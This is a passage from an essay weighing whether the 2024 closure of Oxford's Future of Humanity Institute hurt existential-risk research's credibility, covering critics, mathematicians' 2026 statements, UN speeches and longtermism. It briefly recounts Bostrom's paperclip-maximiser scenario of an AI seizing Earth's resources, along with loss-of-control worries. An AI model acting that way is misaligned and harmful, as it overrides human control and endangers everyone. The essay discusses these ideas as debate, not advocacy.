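Working outside a university may be harder for people at the start of their careers. Bostrom and Sandberg already had reputations when they left, and could take their questions with them. FHI had started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because applicants for its jobs seemed too attached to narrow topics. The programme gave scholars two years to explore different topics. Donors still pay to train young researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $639,000 in 2024 for MATS Research, more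 than four times what it recommended for Bostrom's initiative. But MATS trains people in AI alignment, a subject chosen before they arrive.

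## Did the research lose credibility?

Most people who commented on FHI's closure took it as confirmation of what they already thought. Two of them reacted in opposite ways, but neither had learned anything new about the research from Oxford's decision. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, had criticised Bostrom's support for human genetic enhancement since at least 2006. Its Biopolitical Times blog post *End of the Future of Humanity* called the closure good news for humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* wrote a Harry Potter pastiche in which Harry shouts that in a thousand years people might remember Oxford only because FHI was there.

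### Eugenics and the founding paper

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now an outspoken opponent, called the work of FHI and its offshoots "eugenics on steroids". Torres found Bostrom's 1996 email, but the more serious part of the argument concerns the 2002 paper in which Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". The paper discussed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that humanity could become less intelligent if less intelligent people had more children. That was a central worry of the eugenics movement, and Torres thinks the field inherited it.

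The reply is that Bostrom's article set the danger aside, arguing that human evolution is too slow to matter before other developments overtake it. The case for preventing a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic also does not depend on any claim about who has children.

Torres is right about the field's origins, though. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) sorted the academic literature into ten clusters by comparing which works each document cites. One cluster is about transhumanism, which has little direct bearing on how to prevent a catastrophe. The paper attributes this cluster's presence partly to early researchers' ties to transhumanism, citing Bostrom as an example. Those ties are a good reason to question the researchers' assumptions about which futures are desirable, but they don't help anyone estimate how likely a pandemic is.

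Torres also argues that longtermism leads to extreme conclusions. Even a terrible war might seem justified if it slightly lowered the chance of extinction, given the astronomical number of future lives at stake. In a Farsight article published before the closure, Torres presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's willingness to risk war to stop advanced AI as the logical outcome of such beliefs. Sandberg replied there that he had never met a longtermist who condones violence. That may well be true, but Torres's claim is about what the premises imply, and people often don't follow their premises that far. A longtermist could answer more directly that some acts are wrong whatever the stakes, but would then have to give up the idea that astronomical numbers settle every moral question.

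### Was the research any good?

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that FHI's research might have had an impact but that "a good part of it was of low quality", and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She objects to dividing existential risk into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She thinks researchers should instead study the overall level of risk in a society and the institutions that keep raising it.

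Ough illustrates this with diseases that spread from animals to people. Researchers who treat pandemics as a separate hazard might work on better protective equipment. Researchers who look for underlying causes would notice that factory farming makes such outbreaks more frequent and severe, and that it puts everyone at risk while only a few people profit. FHI's usual answer was that studying underlying causes is valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institute. That is a reasonable account of how forty people should spend their time, but it is less convincing as a defence of the picture of risk they gave to governments, which can regulate farms.

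Many researchers in the field have come to share Cremer's view. Jehn and colleagues, several of whom work at CSER, cite Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) as the clearest example of assessing each hazard separately, and list later papers that criticise this approach as too simple. Some of these papers use a method from disaster research to assess people's exposure, vulnerability and ability to respond to a hazard, as well as its likelihood. So this criticism has changed existential-risk research more than it has discredited it. Cremer's broader charge of low quality is harder to assess, because Ough's account gives no examples of the papers she had in mind.

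Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has a more mixed opinion. He told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their prominence with significant research, unlike Stephen Hawking, Jared Diamond and Steven Pinker, who had written about humanity's prospects without acquiring deep expertise in the subject. But Baum thinks their best-known picture of AI is out of date. In Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser" thought experiment, a powerful AI system told to improve a paperclip factory improves itself until it can turn the whole Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Baum expects many AI systems to exist alongside one another, with no single system taking over. He thought it a little harsh to call the earlier forecast a mistake, since hardly any meaningful AI existed when Bostrom made it, and he allowed that the technology might still develop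 as Bostrom described.

### What the defenders can claim

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said that topics once confined to the margins of one philosophy department were now pursued by AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres. It also claimed to have shown that rigorous research on humanity's future was possible, which is roughly what Cremer disputes. The first claim is largely true, but an AI company can hire people to work on safety because of problems with its own product, without having any opinion of FHI's papers.

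Similarly, Ord said in his eulogy that FHI's offspring were alive and well. Sandberg was more careful, writing that FHI had been very successful at producing successors, "although many are not FHI-like or have different goals." He also warned against judging an institute by how long it lasts, because some organisations outlive their purpose and use up resources that could go to new ones.

It was easy to overestimate how secure FHI's successors were. Three days after the closure, Häggström named four institutes that FHI had helped to inspire and hoped its ideas would live on there. One of them, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, closed the following year.

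### What a closure can show

These disputes concern at least three things: the character of particular people, FHI's behaviour as an institution, and the arguments in its research. The closure is relevant mainly to the institution's behaviour. A university that stops an institute from hiring and then lets its contracts lapse has shown that it no longer wants to manage that institute. Cremer also criticised how FHI was run, telling Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness might suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a deeply political setting.

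The closure is much weaker evidence about anyone's character. Torres understood that the email had been the last straw for the Faculty of Philosophy, according to a Guardian article quoted by the political scientist Daniel Drezner. But Torres did not work there, and the university told Bostrom that the email played no part. Even if Torres is right, the closure would show only how the Faculty reacted to the email, which anyone can read and judge.

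There is no sign that Oxford asked outside experts to review FHI's research. If it had, and had closed the institute because they thought the research was bad, that would have been real evidence against FHI's arguments. Oxford's public thanks to the researchers are too routine to count for much either way.

The Faculty's later plans suggest that it was still interested in the future of AI. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the lab was meant to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more deference to classical philosophy. However, the lab may not study extinction, since its stated focus is flourishing.

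The closure could still have damaged the research's credibility indirectly. A civil servant who had never read a paper on existential risk had a reason to take one seriously if it came from Oxford. Researchers who moved to a small nonprofit can make the same arguments, but they no longer have Oxford's name to help persuade people who don't know their work.

### Academics

The best publication figures stop just after the closure. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents mentioning "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", the broader term for disasters that could kill a significant fraction of humanity. They found 3,437 and removed many unrelated ones, such as papers about an illness that threatens one patient's life. The number of documents per year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, perhaps because researchers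 had turned to COVID-19.

This growth took place partly during FHI's hiring freeze, so the literature could expand without a healthy FHI. But Jehn and colleagues downloaded their data on 3 July 2024, eleven weeks after the closure, so the data cover little of what followed. They also found that a small group of authors wrote many of the articles, and their count includes documents that mention the terms only in passing. The growth may therefore not reflect credibility outside the field, since a small community can publish more every year without persuading anyone else.

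More recent evidence comes from mathematicians, most of whom had no previous connection with the field. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president on 16 September 2026 about existential risk from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that mathematicians could see "independently, and very clearly" how worrying the speed of AI development was. His post appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, who supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

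The signatories chose to take part, so their views don't show what a typical mathematician thinks. But they are prominent academics who put their names to a concern that might once have embarrassed them. Green attributes this to the progress mathematicians have seen in AI, and he doesn't mention Bostrom or FHI.

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took longer to become interested. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won the same medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel.

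In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be. Climate change had always been his "anxiety of choice". He had avoided reading about extinction risk partly because he feared that the arguments might persuade him and that he would then have to act. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Nobody released the recording. Gowers suspects this was because he had raised only the objections people first think of, which the field already had replies to.

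By October 2026 he had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finishing it within a day of receiving it, and found it better than he expected. He still declined to recommend any particular view of the risk, because he was "far too uncertain". He has not been persuaded, but he now thinks the arguments deserve an answer. That is close to what academics mean by credibility, since they take many theories seriously without believing them. He is only one mathematician, and philosophers and economists may judge the arguments differently. The closest thing to a test among them is the Global Priorities Institute's record in leading journals, which mostly predates the closure.

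### Governments

Government interest in catastrophic risk survived the closure, although some of the evidence for this probably reflects earlier decisions. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, published a Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security later that year. Its task order number suggests that the department commissioned it in 2023, so it can't show what officials thought after FHI closed. Contact between researchers and officials has continued at a lower level. Sundaram and Mani (2025), two CSER researchers, thanked a member of the UN's disaster-risk office for support in drafting their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

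On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. FHI had been warning about loss of control since before most governments had an AI policy.

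The next day Guterres spoke to the Security Council about more familiar dangers. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he warned of AI choosing targets in war, falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. A diplomat can worry about all of these without believing that a superintelligent machine might wipe out humanity. The speeches are good evidence that the UN takes AI risk seriously, but weak evidence that it accepts the field's more distinctive claims.

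Politicians used to draw on FHI's work more directly. In 2021, British prime minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Guterres can now refer governments to the UN's own scientific panel on AI, which gives every country the same evidence. If officials cite FHI's former researchers less often, that may be because they have other experts to ask.

Governments also disagree about what to do. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that in September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation. A government that prefers self-regulation may still believe the warnings but give more weight to growth or to competition with China, so policy is a poor guide to whether officials find the research credible.

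### The public

Evidence about the public is weaker. Green wrote that mainstream news organisations were reporting AI's possible existential risk, and Gowers noticed that it had suddenly become a hot topic in the weeks before his post. Green also wrote that people often replied by asking whether we hadn't heard this before and whether it was just hype from AI companies. People who ask the second question distrust the companies, not necessarily academic researchers, but they may not always separate the two.

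Polls about fear of AI don't measure trust in existential-risk research. Someone can fear AI because of a film, a lost job or a chatbot's bad advice, and have no view of the research. Drezner argues that even people who work on these risks draw heavily on science fiction, because superintelligent AI has no precedent. To measure a change in trust, pollsters would need to ask whether people trust researchers who study human extinction, and compare the answers with responses to the same question from before April 2024.

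### Why before and after is a poor comparison

Even perfect polls from before and after the closure would not isolate its effect. The FTX collapse and the email scandal were recent enough that the damage from both could still have been spreading when FHI closed, so they would be at least as plausible a cause of any fall in the field's reputation. AI also improved rapidly throughout, which made warnings about it easier to believe, and growing concern about AI could easily have hidden any harm the closure did.

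One way round the problem is to compare FHI with a similar centre that stayed open. A researcher could count how often other academics cite each centre's papers and calculate

(FHI after − FHI before) − (CSER after − CSER before).

Comparing the two centres would cancel out anything that affected both equally. The general excitement about AI would not fully cancel out, because FHI worked more on AI than CSER did, and neither would the email scandal, which was mostly FHI's. FHI had also been shrinking since 2020, so the period before its closure would already include much of the decline. Some of its readers may have turned to CSER after April 2024, which would make the closure look worse for the field than it was.

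Comparing subjects would be easier. AI progress has done little to make a supervolcano or a nuclear winter seem more likely, so if research on those risks lost readers after 2024 while similar work in ordinary disaster studies did not, that would be stronger evidence of lost credibility. Researchers could repeat Jehn and colleagues' method to check this once enough papers written after the closure have appeared.

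### Concern about AI without longtermism

Concern about AI seems to have gained ground, and people can arrive at it without accepting longtermism. When Gowers explains why Tsimerman's institute is worthwhile, he calculates that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That figure is 0.1% of the people alive today and includes no future people.

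The case for reducing extinction risk depends more on longtermism when the probabilities are tiny. Reducing the risk by one in a hundred million would save about 80 present lives in expectation, and a donor might reasonably prefer to buy malaria nets. The same reduction looks enormously valuable only to someone who also counts future people. As people came to think that AI might kill them or their children, they had less need to appeal to future people, and Gowers, for example, worried about his one-year-old grandson.

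Some academics are seriously concerned about extinction but openly hostile to longtermism. In the month FHI closed, Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world, counted longtermism among the "absurd theories" he had to take apart for his students. Yet he wanted more research on existential risk. He argued that so few organisations pay for it that a handful of billionaires have an outsized influence on the ideas, and that philanthropic foundations should fund some better ideas.

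The philosopher Eric Schliesser takes a similar position in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (2026). Nielsen is a scientist who withdrew his popular online textbook on neural networks in November 2026 because he no longer wanted to help train people for the AI companies. He asks readers to imagine that all the technological dangers of the twentieth century, from the hydrogen bomb to the hole in the ozone layer, had arrived in 1901, with equally difficult sets in 1902 and 1903. Societies needed decades to build institutions that could handle the real dangers. Nielsen argues that they won't have decades if superintelligent AI speeds up technology a hundredfold, and that it hardly matters whether people or machines control the new powers. Schliesser agrees that this is the central problem but is a little more hopeful, because countries managed several of the twentieth-century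 dangers at once despite their political differences.

Schliesser still rejects longtermism but is friendlier to effective altruism. He wrote that his effective-altruist friends could "show their faces in polite society anew" after the disgrace of Bankman-Fried. His evidence was a flattering interview with William MacAskill in the Sunday Times, prompted by Anthropic's stock-market flotation and the charitable donations expected to follow. On this evidence, effective altruism's recovery is based largely on money and doesn't show that anyone has become more willing to count the interests of people who may live in a million years. No known survey measures longtermism's standing directly, so the view that it hasn't recovered along with AI risk rests on the impressions of a few writers, some of whom disliked it all along.

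Schliesser complained that the interviewer never asked how far effective altruism is responsible for bringing humanity closer to extinction. The same question applies to FHI. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, praised *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and Ough suggests that executives like him might have been less alert to AI's power if Bostrom had described it less vividly. On this view, the problem with FHI's research is that ambitious people found it credible. Bostrom told Ough it was too early to tell whether the institute had been a success.
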